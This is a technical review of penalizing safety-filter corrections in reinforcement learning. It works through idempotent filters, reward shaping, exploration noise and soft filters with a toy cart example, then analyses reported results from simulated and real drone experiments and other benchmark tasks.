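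The penalty is not needed to make the best safe policy optimal. *FAITH* (2026), a method for systems with many state dimensions, accordingly trains a task policy behind a learned filter and adds no safety term to the task reward, so that safety and return do not compete in the policy's objective.

This is compatible with the plateau described earlier, where a policy that proposes 3 has no gradient to follow. The theorem is about which policy is best, and it preserves an algorithm's convergence guarantee only under the guarantee's original conditions, such as sufficient exploration. An algorithm that keeps a table of values and tries every action in every state is unaffected by a plateau, since it compares values instead of following a gradient. For an algorithm that follows gradients, convergence may mean only that the policy has stopped changing, which also happens on a plateau. The case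 for a penalty is therefore that it helps the algorithm find a good policy, but it may also change which policy is best.

### Filtering twice

The following argument and the worked examples after it do not come from a published paper, so each step is here to be checked.

A filter that returns only safe actions, and returns safe actions unchanged, has no further effect when applied to its own output:

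F(x, F(x,u)) = F(x,u).

For any policy π, we can define a policy π̄ that proposes the action the filter would have executed, π̄(x) = F(x, π(x)). When π̄ runs behind the filter, the system executes F(x, F(x, π(x))), which equals F(x, π(x)). Starting from the same state, the two policies therefore produce the same executed actions, states and task rewards. They differ only in that the filter never corrects π̄.

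Write J(π) for the expected task return of π behind the filter and C(π) for the expected discounted sum of its squared corrections. The penalized objective is

J_w(π) = J(π) − w · C(π).

C is never negative, so J_w(π) is at most J(π) for every policy, and the best penalized return can't exceed the best task return. It also can't fall short of it. If π* has the best task return, then the policy that proposes F(x, π*(x)) has the same task return and pays no penalty. Hence

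max J_w = max J, for every w ≥ 0.

For w above 0, a policy reaches this maximum only if its task return is the best possible and C is zero, so the penalty breaks ties among policies with the best task return. If the cart should go as fast as safety permits, then one metre from the wall, proposals of 1, 1.2 and 3 are all optimal without the penalty, but only 1 is optimal with it. If the best speed is 0.5, then 0.5 is the only optimal proposal with or without the penalty.

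The size of w doesn't affect this result, so weights of 0.01 and 100 select the same optimal policies. The correction doesn't have to be squared either, because the argument works for any penalty that is zero for safe proposals and positive for the rest. It also works for stochastic policies, if the new policy draws a proposal from the old one and filters it. If the filter is more cautious than necessary, the penalty doesn't change the best return achievable with that filter, nor does it recover any return lost to the extra caution.

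C counts corrections only in states the policy visits, so even with the tie-breaking, an optimal policy may make unsafe proposals in states it never reaches.

In the earlier half-second cart example, the penalty gave the cart a reason to slow down one metre from the wall, even though the filter allowed 1 m/s there. That calculation assumed that the policy would keep proposing 1 m/s half a metre from the wall and be penalized for the correction. Once the policy learns to propose 0.5 m/s at that distance, a first action of 1 m/s leads to no penalty, so the cart no longer has a reason to slow down earlier. The penalty discourages actions inside the safe set only when the current policy would make mistakes later, and a policy that can fix those mistakes directly loses no performance in the end.

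### Two meanings of a changed goal

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reached much the same conclusion informally. They write that the penalty by itself does not "maximize the true reward", but that combining it with filtered training should lead to an optimal, safe policy. They reason that an optimal policy would never propose an action that the filter corrects, since it would be penalized for the proposal and would not get to execute it. They do not explain why a policy can avoid corrections without losing reward, but the argument about filtering twice does. They add that in practice the penalty weight does affect the policy, and that nothing guarantees that the trained policy proposes only safe actions.

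Markgraf and colleagues state that adding a penalty changes the optimization goal. They illustrate this with a plot of the critic's value over all actions in one state. The penalty turns the plateau outside the safe set into a slope.

Both claims are right. The penalty changes the objective function because it changes the score of every policy that the filter ever corrects, but it doesn't change which executed actions are optimal. Gradient updates depend on the whole function, so the penalty can greatly affect learning even when the best policy stays the same.

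The penalty can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Let the reward be the executed speed and let w = 1. If a policy proposes 3, the filter reduces it to 1, and the policy scores 1 − 4 = −3. A policy that proposes 0.2 scores 0.2, so the penalized objective ranks it higher, although it earns a fifth of the task reward. This is harmless as long as the policy can also propose 1, which scores 1 and beats both. If the algorithm had to choose between 3 and 0.2, the penalty would make it choose the one that earns less task reward. In every failure described below, something prevents the policy from proposing exactly what the filter would execute.

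### Why this is not potential-based shaping

Adding terms to a reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and the best-known result about it seems to rule out what the last argument shows. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, ask which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer is a bonus of the form

γΦ(x′) − Φ(x),

where Φ, called the potential, assigns any number you like to each state. (This Φ has nothing to do with the filter.) The bonus pays the policy for moving to states of higher potential and charges it for moving back.

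It is easy to see why this is safe. Along a trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, …, the discounted bonuses are

γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀) + γ²Φ(x₂) − γΦ(x₁) + …,

and everything cancels except −Φ(x₀), provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every policy that starts in x₀ gets the same constant added to its return. The bonus therefore preserves the order of all policies and not just the identity of the best one, so it does no harm even when a small network can represent only a few of them.

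The correction penalty does not have this form because it depends on the proposal, and two proposals that lead to the same next state can incur different penalties. Ng and colleagues also prove that any addition outside their family may make a suboptimal policy look optimal, unless one makes further assumptions about the task. Filtered training satisfies such an assumption when the filter is idempotent, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Every penalized proposal then has an unpenalized alternative with the same reward and next state. The penalty therefore does not change the best behaviour in these tasks, although penalizing actions can change it in others.

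*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the set of optimal policies in a given task. The correction penalty can fail to preserve this set even under ideal conditions, because it makes policies that rely on the filter suboptimal. It still preserves the optimal return, and every optimal way of acting remains available.

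Potential-based shaping cannot remove the plateau, even though it has the stronger guarantee. Proposals of 1.2 and 3 take the cart to the same next state, so they receive the same bonus whatever the potential is.

### Without the filter, the penalty moves the optimum

The argument fails if the system executes the unfiltered proposals and uses the corrections only to penalize the policy, because π and π̄ then no longer execute the same actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried this combination, among others, in their drone simulations.

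Let the reward be ku, where k > 0 is the reward for each extra unit of speed, and let the actions up to 1 be safe. For u above 1, the policy receives

ku − w(u − 1)².

The slope of this expression is k − 2w(u − 1), which is zero at

u = 1 + k/(2w).

With k = 1, the best proposal is 1.5 for w = 1, 1.05 for w = 10 and 1.005 for w = 100. It approaches the limit as the weight grows but never reaches it, because the reward from a violation grows linearly with its size, at rate k, while the penalty grows with the square. For any weight, a small enough violation therefore adds more reward than the penalty removes.

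Penalizing the correction itself instead of its square removes this problem. Above the limit, the policy receives ku − w(u − 1), which has slope k − w. If w is greater than k, the slope is negative above 1, and the best proposal is exactly 1. (If w equals k, the limit is still optimal, but so is every speed above it.) Optimization theorists call such a penalty exact because a finite weight gives precisely the solution of the constrained problem, and raising the weight further does not change that solution.

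*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a result of this kind for long-run behaviour, though its penalties are for failures, such as crashes, rather than corrections, and its setting has no filter. Under the paper's conditions, some finite penalty always makes the optimal policy both safe and optimal for the task, and larger penalties preserve that optimality. To illustrate with the cart, suppose its top speed is 3 and any speed above 1 incurs a fixed penalty β. The best unsafe speed, 3, yields 3k − β, and the best safe speed, 1, yields k, so any β above 2k makes 1 the best speed. Finding this threshold requires knowing both the value of speed and the largest possible violation. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute in realistic problems.

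In a task with many steps, k is the action's effect on the whole future return, not just the present reward, so it differs from state to state. Without a filter, a single squared penalty therefore leaves a different violation in each state. With the filter on, going beyond the limit adds no return, so k drops to zero there and even a tiny squared penalty brings the optimum back to the boundary.

### Exploration noise pushes the mean inwards

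The penalty can still shift the optimum in filtered training if the policy has to be random. Suppose the policy draws each proposal from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ. The ideal policy π̄ would draw from this distribution and move every unsafe draw to the boundary, but a normal distribution can't do this because it always has a tail beyond the boundary. If σ is fixed, the policy can reduce the penalty on that tail only by moving its mean.

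To see how far, keep the cart one metre from the wall, with the filter on and a reward of k times the executed speed. Let

d = (1 − μ)/σ

be the distance from the mean to the limit, measured in standard deviations. It is positive if the mean is safe and negative if it is not. Write N(d) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below d, and n(d) for its density at d. A proposal is then safe with probability N(d). The overshoot of a proposal is u − 1 if u is above 1 and zero otherwise, and its average is

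m = σ[n(d) − d(1 − N(d))].

The mean executed speed is μ − m, since the filter removes exactly the overshoot.

Raising μ slightly raises the executed speed only for proposals that are already safe, because the filter cuts the others to 1 anyway. The average reward therefore rises at the rate kN(d). The average squared overshoot rises at the rate 2m, so the average penalty rises at the rate 2wm. At the best mean the two rates are equal:

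kN(d) = 2wσ[n(d) − d(1 − N(d))].

As d grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so there is only one solution, and a larger w moves it further into the safe set.

The mean sits exactly on the limit when d = 0. There N(0) = 1/2 and n(0) = 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and the condition becomes

w = √(2π)·k/(4σ) ≈ 0.627k/σ.

Below this weight, the best mean is unsafe and relies on the filter to some extent. Above it, the mean keeps a margin inside the boundary. For k = 1 and σ = 0.2, the threshold is about 3.1. Solving the equation numerically for three weights gives:

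| w | Mean proposal | Mean executed speed | Share of proposals corrected | Executed speed with the noise turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 71% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 29% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 6% | 0.68 |

As a check on the row for w = 10, the solution d = 0.565 puts the mean at 1 − 0.2 · 0.565 = 0.887. At this d, N(d) = 0.714 and n(d) = 0.340, so the bracket is 0.340 − 0.565 · 0.286 = 0.178. Multiplying by 2wσ = 4 gives 0.714, which equals the left side. The average overshoot is 0.2 · 0.178 = 0.036, so the mean executed speed is 0.851.

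The best possible executed speed is 1, so the policy gives up 4% of the reward during training at w = 1, 15% at w = 10 and 32% at w = 100. Without a penalty, the left side of the condition is always positive, so the mean drifts outwards without end, and the executed speed approaches 1 while the filter corrects nearly every proposal. Here, then, a larger weight reduces reliance on the filter but also lowers task return, a trade-off that would never occur under ideal conditions.

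Turning the noise off after training recovers only part of the loss. At w = 1 the policy proposes 1.11, the filter reduces it to 1, and nothing is lost. At w = 100 the policy still proposes its learned mean of 0.68, although 1 would be safe without noise.

The shift disappears as the noise gets smaller. Suppose that w is fixed and the policy puts its mean exactly on the limit. Its average overshoot is then 0.399σ and its average squared overshoot σ²/2, so its average penalized reward is

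k − 0.399kσ − wσ²/2,

which tends to k as σ goes to zero. A mean that stayed a distance δ inside the limit would tend to a reward of k(1 − δ), and one that stayed δ outside would tend to k − wδ². Both are less than k, so the best mean has to approach the limit. With w = 10, reducing σ from 0.2 to 0.05 moves the best mean from 0.89 to 1.005 and the mean executed speed from 0.85 to 0.98.

If the algorithm learns σ along with the mean, the penalty favors a smaller σ near the boundary, because less noise means fewer and smaller corrections. SAC, for example, counteracts this by rewarding randomness, so its final policy depends on the balance between that reward, the task reward and the penalty. Algorithms with a deterministic policy avoid the shift in principle, even though they add noise to explore. Their critic's target uses the noise-free proposal at the next state, so it counts later corrections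 for a policy that can propose actions exactly on the boundary.

The size of the shift also depends on where the best action is. If the best speed is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, the limit is 2.5 standard deviations away and only about 0.6% of proposals exceed it, so a moderate penalty weight hardly matters. This agrees with Markgraf and colleagues' results with A2C's stochastic policies. Penalties helped in their two balancing tasks, where the best actions are mostly inside the safe set, and slightly lowered the return in the navigation task, where the best safe actions tend to be on its boundary. The support is weak because they did not vary the noise, and they point to the difficulty of weighing safety against the task and to how well A2C already did in navigation without a penalty.

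### Filters that change safe actions

The argument holds only if the filter leaves its own output unchanged. Projection onto a fixed safe set has this property. So does a filter that replaces every action it classifies as unsafe with one fixed backup action, even if some of those actions are safe, because it returns the backup action unchanged when the policy proposes it.

If a filter blends actions, penalizing its corrections changes what the policy optimizes. Suppose the filter always executes the average of the proposal and a backup action of 0, which means standing still. To execute 0.8, the policy must propose 1.6 and be penalized for a correction of 0.8. If it proposes 0.8, the filter executes 0.4. Only proposing the backup action avoids the penalty, so the penalty pulls the policy towards standing still, and a larger penalty weight strengthens that pull.

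Soft limits have a milder effect of the same kind. A softened filter weighs the size of the correction against the size of the remaining violation. Take a filter that minimizes ½(v − u)² + (ρ/2)(v − 1)² whenever the proposal u is above 1. It executes

v = (u + ρ)/(1 + ρ).

With ρ = 9, it turns a proposal of 3 into 1.2, and it would turn a proposal of 1.2 into 1.02. A policy without a penalty can exploit this by proposing ever higher speeds, since each increase still gets a tenth of the way through. To execute a speed v above 1, it has to propose v + ρ(v − 1), so the correction is ρ(v − 1). With a reward of kv and a penalty weight w, the best executed speed is

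v = 1 + k/(2wρ²),

or about 1.006 for k = 1 and w = 1. In this case the penalty does change the optimal behaviour, and for the better, because what it takes away is return that the policy earned by breaking the limit.

The filter in the drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues was soft, but it penalized the remaining violation with both a linear and a squared term. The linear term acts like the exact penalty described above, so the filter brings small overshoots all the way back to the limit and only partly corrects larger ones.

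The same experiments also depart from the ideal because the policy was trained with the standard one-step filter but evaluated with the multi-step filter, using a two-step horizon. The multi-step filter may change a safe action now to avoid a bigger change later, and its output depends on what the policy would propose next, so filtering one action twice is not enough to show that a policy needs no correction. The multi-step filter may also still correct a policy that learned to avoid corrections from the one-step filter.

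### Policies that cannot copy the filter

Even an ideal filter and a deterministic policy may not be enough, because the network must also be able to represent the policy π̄. The projection has a kink wherever a limit starts to bind, and a small network may only be able to round it off. The same weights determine the proposals in all states, so removing a correction in one state can make the proposal worse in another. The filter may also use the full state of the system while the policy observes only part of it, and then no network of any size can propose what the filter would execute.

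A version of the cart example with two half-second steps shows the downside this can have. The cart starts one metre from the wall, and the filter limits its speed in metres per second to its current distance from the wall in metres. The reward at each step is the executed speed, without discounting. A policy that observes the distance proposes 1 and then 0.5 m/s. It earns the maximum possible reward of 1.5 and incurs no penalty at any penalty weight.

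Now suppose the policy can't observe its distance, so it has to propose the same speed c both times. Without a penalty, it can propose 1. The filter then cuts the second action to 0.5, in effect supplying the information the policy lacks, and the policy still earns the full 1.5.

With a penalty, this help has a price. For c between 2/3 and 1, the first action passes and leaves the cart 1 − 0.5c from the wall. The filter corrects the second action by c − (1 − 0.5c) = 1.5c − 1. The penalized return is

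1 + 0.5c − w(1.5c − 1)²,

and setting its slope to zero gives

c = 2/3 + 1/(9w), for w ≥ 1/3.

At w = 1 the best speed c is 0.78, and the task return falls from 1.5 to 1.39. As w grows, c falls towards 2/3, the fastest constant speed that the filter never corrects, and the return falls towards 1.33, 11% below 1.5. A constant-speed policy cannot copy the filter, so it can avoid corrections only by driving too slowly on the first step.

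The distance loss leads the blind policy to yet another speed. At the second step, this loss registers that a lower c would bring the proposal closer to the allowed speed. It does not register that a lower c at the first step would also have left more room. Its slope with respect to c is 2w(1.5c − 1), whereas the penalty in the reward has a slope of 3w(1.5c − 1). The task return still rises by 0.5 for each unit of c, so if both states count equally, the policy settles where 0.5 = 2w(1.5c − 1), which is

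c = 2/3 + 1/(6w), for w ≥ 1/2.

At w = 1, that is 0.83, and the task return is 1.42. The blind policy earns more than the policy with the penalty in its reward, but it also relies more on the filter, which corrects its second action by 0.25 instead of 0.17.

Markgraf and colleagues describe this short-sightedness in general terms, writing that the distance loss leads to a different optimal value function from the penalty in the reward. Training with the filter in the policy would then no longer have the same optimum as training with it in the environment. This is correct for the blind cart but too strong for a policy that can represent anything, because such a policy can propose actions that are already filtered, which also brings the distance loss to zero. A cart that knows its distance does best under either design by proposing 1 and then 0.5, although training with the distance loss may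 not find that policy.

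## How does the weight trade return and learning speed against reliance on the filter?

The weight changes how a trained policy behaves, especially without the filter, even though in theory every positive weight selects the same optimal policies. In their drone simulations, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies behind a filter at weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, then flew them with and without it. The policies trained at w = 1 earned the highest return with the filter, but lost 85% of that return on average without it. The policies trained at w = 10 earned 1.6% less with the filter, but their average return did not drop without it.

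### The flying task

The policy sees twelve numbers (the drone's position, velocity, three angles and their rates of change) and sets the thrust of four rotors 50 times a second. It has five seconds to fly a figure eight in three dimensions, which makes 250 steps. The reward at each step is

exp(−2d²),

where d is the distance in metres between the drone and the point it should have reached by then. Perfect tracking earns 1 per step and 250 per flight. An error of 10 cm still earns 0.98, while an error of 50 cm earns 0.61 and an error of 1 m only 0.14.

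The drone has to stay within position limits that lie 5% inside the figure and keep each component of its velocity below 2 m/s, its angles within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) and its rotation rates within 2 radians per second. The predictive filter plans 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used PPO, which samples each action from a probability distribution and restricts how much a single update can change the policy. They trained every variant five times with different random seeds and tested it from 100 starting states. The returns they report include only the task reward, so a large penalty weight does not directly lower them.

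### Three changes to training

The study changes ordinary training by filtering every action, penalizing corrections in the reward, and using safe resets to choose where episodes begin. Ordinary training may start the drone anywhere within its limits, including states from which no action can prevent a violation. With safe resets, the algorithm draws a random state, uses the filter to search for a safe plan from there, and draws again if it finds none.

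Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig give the results for all eight combinations in *Improving Safety Filter Integration for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*. They set the penalty weight to 1 wherever they used the penalty, and they kept the filter on in all the test flights. The input rate of change measures how jerkily the policy and filter together drive the rotors. Values after ± are standard deviations.

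| Filtered actions | Correction penalty | Safe resets | Return | Input rate of change | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 16.4 ± 17.0 | 82.8% |
| no | yes | no | 210.0 ± 14.4 | 6.6 ± 17.1 | 71.6% |
| no | no | yes | 213.3 ± 15.8 | 23.4 ± 15.3 | 73.3% |
| no | yes | yes | 210.9 ± 14.6 | 6.1 ± 7.6 | 67.4% |
| yes | no | no | 206.1 ± 12.9 | 9.5 ± 2.4 | 8.3% |
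| yes | yes | no | 208.6 ± 14.2 | 11.1 ± 10.3 | 8.4% |
| yes | no | yes | 211.3 ± 15.3 | 10.9 ± 10.4 | 0.23% |
| yes | yes | yes | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 7.5 ± 3.3 | 0.22% |

All three changes together gave the highest return, but safe resets alone came within a point of it. Adding safe resets raised the return in all four possible comparisons, by 0.9 to 13.1 points. Part of this gain may come from the test setup, because the 100 test flights also began in states that the filter had certified. Training with safe resets had therefore used the same kind of starting state.

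The penalty's effect is less consistent. It raised the return by 9.8 points in ordinary training, 2.5 in training with filtered actions, and 2.8 in training with filtered actions and safe resets, but lowered it by 2.4 points in training with safe resets alone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that penalizing corrections increases the return and makes the inputs smoother. Each claim holds in three of the four comparisons. The inputs became less smooth in filtered training without safe resets, where their rate of change rose from 9.5 to 11.1.

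The penalty barely improved safety during training once the filter was on, because the drone no longer executed the unsafe proposals. Without filtering, the penalty only reduced the share of steps that broke a limit from 82.8% to 71.6%. The filter reduced that share to 8.3%, and safe resets removed nearly all of the rest, which suggests most of the remaining violations came from starting states where no filter could have prevented them.

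### The weight sweep

For the sweep, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues kept all three changes active and varied only w. They compared the results with baseline policies trained without any of the changes. Some baselines received a fixed penalty β for every step that broke a limit, but training did not converge with β above 1. All the baselines are versions of PPO because two established safe-learning methods, Safe Explorer and constrained policy optimization, did not converge on these tasks.

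The sweep has no run at w = 0. The first experiment's combination of filtered actions and safe resets partly fills this gap because it is the same training without the penalty, but its published results do not include a return without the filter.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input rate of change | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, β = 0 | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 16.4 ± 17.0 | 82.8% |
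| Unfiltered, β = 0.01 | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 | 10.0 ± 13.8 | 78.0% |
| Unfiltered, β = 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 4.7 ± 2.9 | 67.0% |
| Unfiltered, β = 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 74.5% |
| Filtered, w = 0 | 211.3 ± 15.3 | not reported | 10.9 ± 10.4 | 0.23% |
| Filtered, w = 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 9.4 ± 2.9 | 0.23% |
| Filtered, w = 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 ± 3.3 | 0.22% |
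| Filtered, w = 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 3.8 ± 3.0 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, w = 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 3.0 ± 3.1 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, the return changes little for weights between 0 and 10, but at w = 100 it is 5.5% below the best value. The return at w = 1 is about what a drone would earn by staying exactly 28 cm from its target. The equivalent distance is 29 cm at w = 10 and 32 cm at w = 100. The drop at w = 100 is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which exploration noise makes a heavily penalized policy stay away from the limits. This experiment did not vary the noise, so it cannot confirm the cause.

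Filtered training at w = 1 achieved a return 6.9% higher than plain PPO, the baseline without penalties, and 1.8% higher than the best baseline. (These figures follow from the paper's table; its text gives slightly higher ones, 7.3% and 2.0%.) A well-chosen violation penalty therefore provides most of the same advantage over plain PPO, if breaking the limits on two thirds of the training steps is acceptable.

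The standard deviations are similar in every row, between 13 and 17 points with the filter on, and they include variation from both the random seed and the starting state. The starting states probably account for much of the spread, because a drone that starts far from the figure loses reward while it catches up under any policy.

The uncertainty in the 3.4-point difference between w = 1 and w = 10 depends on where the spread comes from. Suppose all five policies at each weight flew from all 100 starting states. If those 500 flights were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 14 · √(2/500), or about 0.9 points, and a difference of 3.4 would be hard to explain by chance. If the whole spread came from the five seeds, the standard error would be 14 · √(2/5), or about 8.9 points, and chance could easily produce a difference of 3.4. The actual standard error lies somewhere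 between these values, so 1.6% is a rough estimate of how much the larger weight reduces return.

The inputs became smoother with every increase in w, and their rate of change at w = 100 was about a third of its value at w = 0.1. The violation penalty also smoothed the baselines' inputs. Reduced chattering is therefore not unique to penalizing corrections, since either penalty discourages actions that press against a limit.

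### Flying without the filter

The policies trained with the two small weights failed when they flew without the filter. Their average return fell from 212.6 to 11.2 at w = 0.1 and from 214.1 to 31.2 at w = 1. A drone would earn about the same return by hovering more than a metre from its target for the whole flight.

The baselines did better without the filter than with it because they had trained without it and the limits no longer restricted their actions. The other policies had trained with the filter, and at w = 0.1 and w = 1 the penalty was evidently too weak to stop them from proposing unsafe actions.

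At w = 10, the average return was 210.7 both with and without the filter. The return without the filter was 179.5 points higher than at w = 1. Even if the seeds caused all of the variation, the standard error of that difference would be about 30 points. The evidence that the larger weight reduces reliance on the filter is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it slightly lowers return.

At w = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50 when the filter was off. No flight can earn more than 250, which is only 0.8 standard deviations above the average, so most of the spread has to come from flights that went badly. If, for example, one flight in sixteen earned 10 points and all the others earned 224, the average would be 211 and the standard deviation 52, close to the published figures. In that case, most flights would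 earn more without the filter, and a few would end in something like a crash. An owner who can afford to lose a drone occasionally might accept this, but the average alone understates the risk.

Raising w to 100 further reduced the standard deviation without the filter, to 19, but lowered average return by another 8 points. The resulting policies were much like the baseline with β = 1. Their average return was 202.4 with the filter, compared with 199.1 for the baseline, and 202.3 without it, compared with 206.8. Smoothness was nearly equal. The large difference was during training, when the filtered runs broke a limit on 0.22% of steps and the baseline on 74.5%.

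A policy can also earn a good return without the filter and still break the limits, because the reward measures only the distance from the figure, and the limits are tighter than the figure. Without the filter, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found fewer violations at larger weights, but some at every weight they tried. With the filter on, none of the test flights broke a limit. They conclude that the filter should stay on even after training with a correction penalty.

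For someone who follows that advice, the sweep gives little reason to go beyond w = 1, except for smoother inputs. The reason to use w = 10 is that filters can fail. If the filter process crashes or its solver runs out of time, a policy trained with w = 10 can usually still fly the figure, though it is much less reliable at staying within the limits. Using this weight lowers return by a percent or two.

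### Learning speed in steps and in hours

The penalty weight that removed most of the reliance on the filter, w = 10, did not slow learning, even though a heavy penalty adds a second goal. Among the filtered runs in the sweep, the one with w = 10 converged fastest. It reached 80% of its final return in about a seventh of the steps that the fastest baseline (β = 0.01) needed, and it passed a return of 200 in 1.8 times fewer steps.

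A plausible reason is that a larger w gives the policy a stronger signal to leave the plateau outside the safe set, but the sweep does not rule out other explanations. The difference between a filtered run and a baseline mostly reflects the filter and the safe resets, because the baseline lacks both of these as well as the penalty.

The two thresholds give such different factors because the filter helps most at the start. An untrained policy without a filter tips the drone over and learns from crashes, whereas with the filter it gathers useful experience from the first flight. Later in training, both kinds of policy can fly and need only fine adjustment, which the filter helps less with. In the experiment with the eight combinations, training with filtered actions and safe resets reached 80% of the final return ten times faster than ordinary training, but passed 200 with only 2.5 times fewer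 steps.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add that the advantage grew as they made the task more complex and its limits harder to respect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a planner for a drifting car also converged faster and earned more reward with a predictive filter than without one.

Counting steps flatters the filter, because each step takes longer to compute. In the simulations, ordinary training took 2.3 milliseconds per step, and training with all three changes took 11.6 at w = 1, about five times as long. The other three weights took between 12.6 and 14.6, with no steady trend. Combining these times with the step counts gives a rough idea of the hours involved:

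| Comparison | Target | Fewer steps | Time per step | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered actions and safe resets against ordinary training | 80% of final return | 10 times | 5 times | about half |
| The same | return of 200 | 2.5 times | 5 times | about double |
| w = 10 against β = 0.01 | 80% of final return | 7 times | 5 times | about 0.7 times |
| The same | return of 200 | 1.8 times | 5 times | about 2.8 times |

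In a fast simulator, the filtered runs reach rough competence sooner in wall-clock time but reach good performance later. On a physical drone running at 50 steps a second, each step takes 20 milliseconds of flight however fast the computer is, so the number of steps matters more than the computing time. A barrier filter could also shorten each training step.

When training already used the filter, the penalty again added almost no computing time. Filtered training with safe resets took 11.7 milliseconds per step without the penalty and 11.6 with it. In otherwise ordinary training, the penalty raised the time from 2.3 to 9.8 milliseconds because the filter had to run just to compute the penalty. If the filter is running anyway, one may as well execute the safe action.

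### Trials on a real drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew policies with w = 0.1, 1 and 10 on a real Crazyflie drone. They trained these policies in a more detailed simulator that includes the drone's internal software, adding random noise and randomly varying the physics to prepare the policies for the real drone.

The task was simpler than the simulated one. The drone flew a flat figure eight twice in 15 seconds. The policy chose only the desired roll and pitch angles, 25 times a second, and a conventional controller turned them into motor commands. The highest possible return was 375. Each type of policy made five flights with the filter on, all from the same starting point.

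| Training | Return | Input rate of change | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, β = 0 | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237.3 ± 15.9 | 47.7% ± 14.6 |
| Unfiltered, β = 1 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 143.8 ± 5.0 | 14.3% ± 12.8 |
| Filtered, w = 0.1 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 234.8 ± 13.0 | 11.9% ± 10.9 |
| Filtered, w = 1 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 199.9 ± 6.0 | 6.3% ± 7.5 |
| Filtered, w = 10 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154.0 ± 8.7 | 2.7% ± 3.0 |

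The three weights rank in the same order as in simulation, with the best return at w = 1. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduced the return by 3.4%, a larger drop than in simulation and many times larger than the spread between repeated flights. The weights are not directly comparable across the two tasks, because the penalty depends on the squared size of the correction, which is a difference in thrust in the first task and a difference in angle in the second. A weight of 10 may therefore penalize corrections heavily in one task and moderately in the other.

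On the real drone, filtered training at w = 1 beat plain PPO by 20%, a much larger margin than in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the filter was more cautious on the drone, so switching it on made a bigger difference to a policy trained without it. The gain over the baseline with β = 1 was only 1.4%, and that baseline flew more smoothly than any of the filtered policies.

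The filter also lacked its usual advantage in learning speed over this baseline. According to the group's project page, *safety filters*, the two approaches converged at roughly the same rate, both faster than plain PPO. Each filtered training step took only about 14% longer than an unfiltered one, because the detailed simulator was so slow that the filter took up little of the total time.

The published results include no flights of the filtered policies with the filter off, so the finding that w = 10 removes most of the reliance on the filter comes from one simulated task. *FAITH* trains PPO behind a filter with no penalty, but it evaluates the policy only with the filter on, so it does not provide the missing filter-off result at w = 0.

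In the real-drone trials, the share of training steps that broke a limit fell from 11.9% at w = 0.1 to 2.7% at w = 10, whereas in the first simulations it stayed at about 0.22% whatever the weight. The standard deviations are as large as the differences, so the trend is tentative, but a plausible explanation is that the filter's model was much less accurate in this task. Its largest measured error was 0.127, compared with 0.02 in the first simulations, and because of outliers Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the filter's error bound at 0.05, below the worst errors they had seen. Such a filter sometimes approves an action that leads to a violation. A policy that has learned to stay away from the limits is less likely to propose such an action, so a larger weight can make training safer even while the filter is on.

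## When does penalizing corrections make learning worse?

A correction penalty helps most when an unpenalized policy keeps proposing unsafe actions even though the best actions for the task are safe. It can make learning worse when the filter rarely intervenes or when the best safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set. The evidence comes from Markgraf and colleagues, who tested the penalty on four simulated tasks with two algorithms. With the penalty in the reward and w = 2, the average return rose in four of the eight task-algorithm combinations and fell in the other four.

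### Four tasks and two algorithms

In two of the tasks, a policy that heads for the goal also moves away from the safety limits. A pendulum has to balance upright, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The filter keeps each system inside a set of states around its balance point, and that point is also the goal.

In the navigation task, a point mass has to take the shortest path to a goal past three obstacles, one of which always stands between the start and the goal. The best safe path runs close to the obstacles, and the action that would be best without them is usually unsafe.

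The fourth task, which Markgraf and colleagues added for the version published in March 2026, is managing a building's energy use. The policy has to keep the indoor temperature near a set point and the electricity bill low. Whether the task's objective agrees with safety depends on which aim dominates at the time.

They trained policies with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, and A2C, which learns a stochastic one, at w = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. They tuned each algorithm's other settings without a filter and then kept them fixed. They trained each variant seven times and evaluated each resulting policy on ten random seeds.

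The table gives the average return with the penalty in the reward. The number in brackets is the average number of interventions per episode, meaning steps where the filter changed the proposal. All returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | −11.5 (0.01) | −13.2 (0.03) | −29.3 (0) | −23.3 (0.07) | −45.5 (0) |
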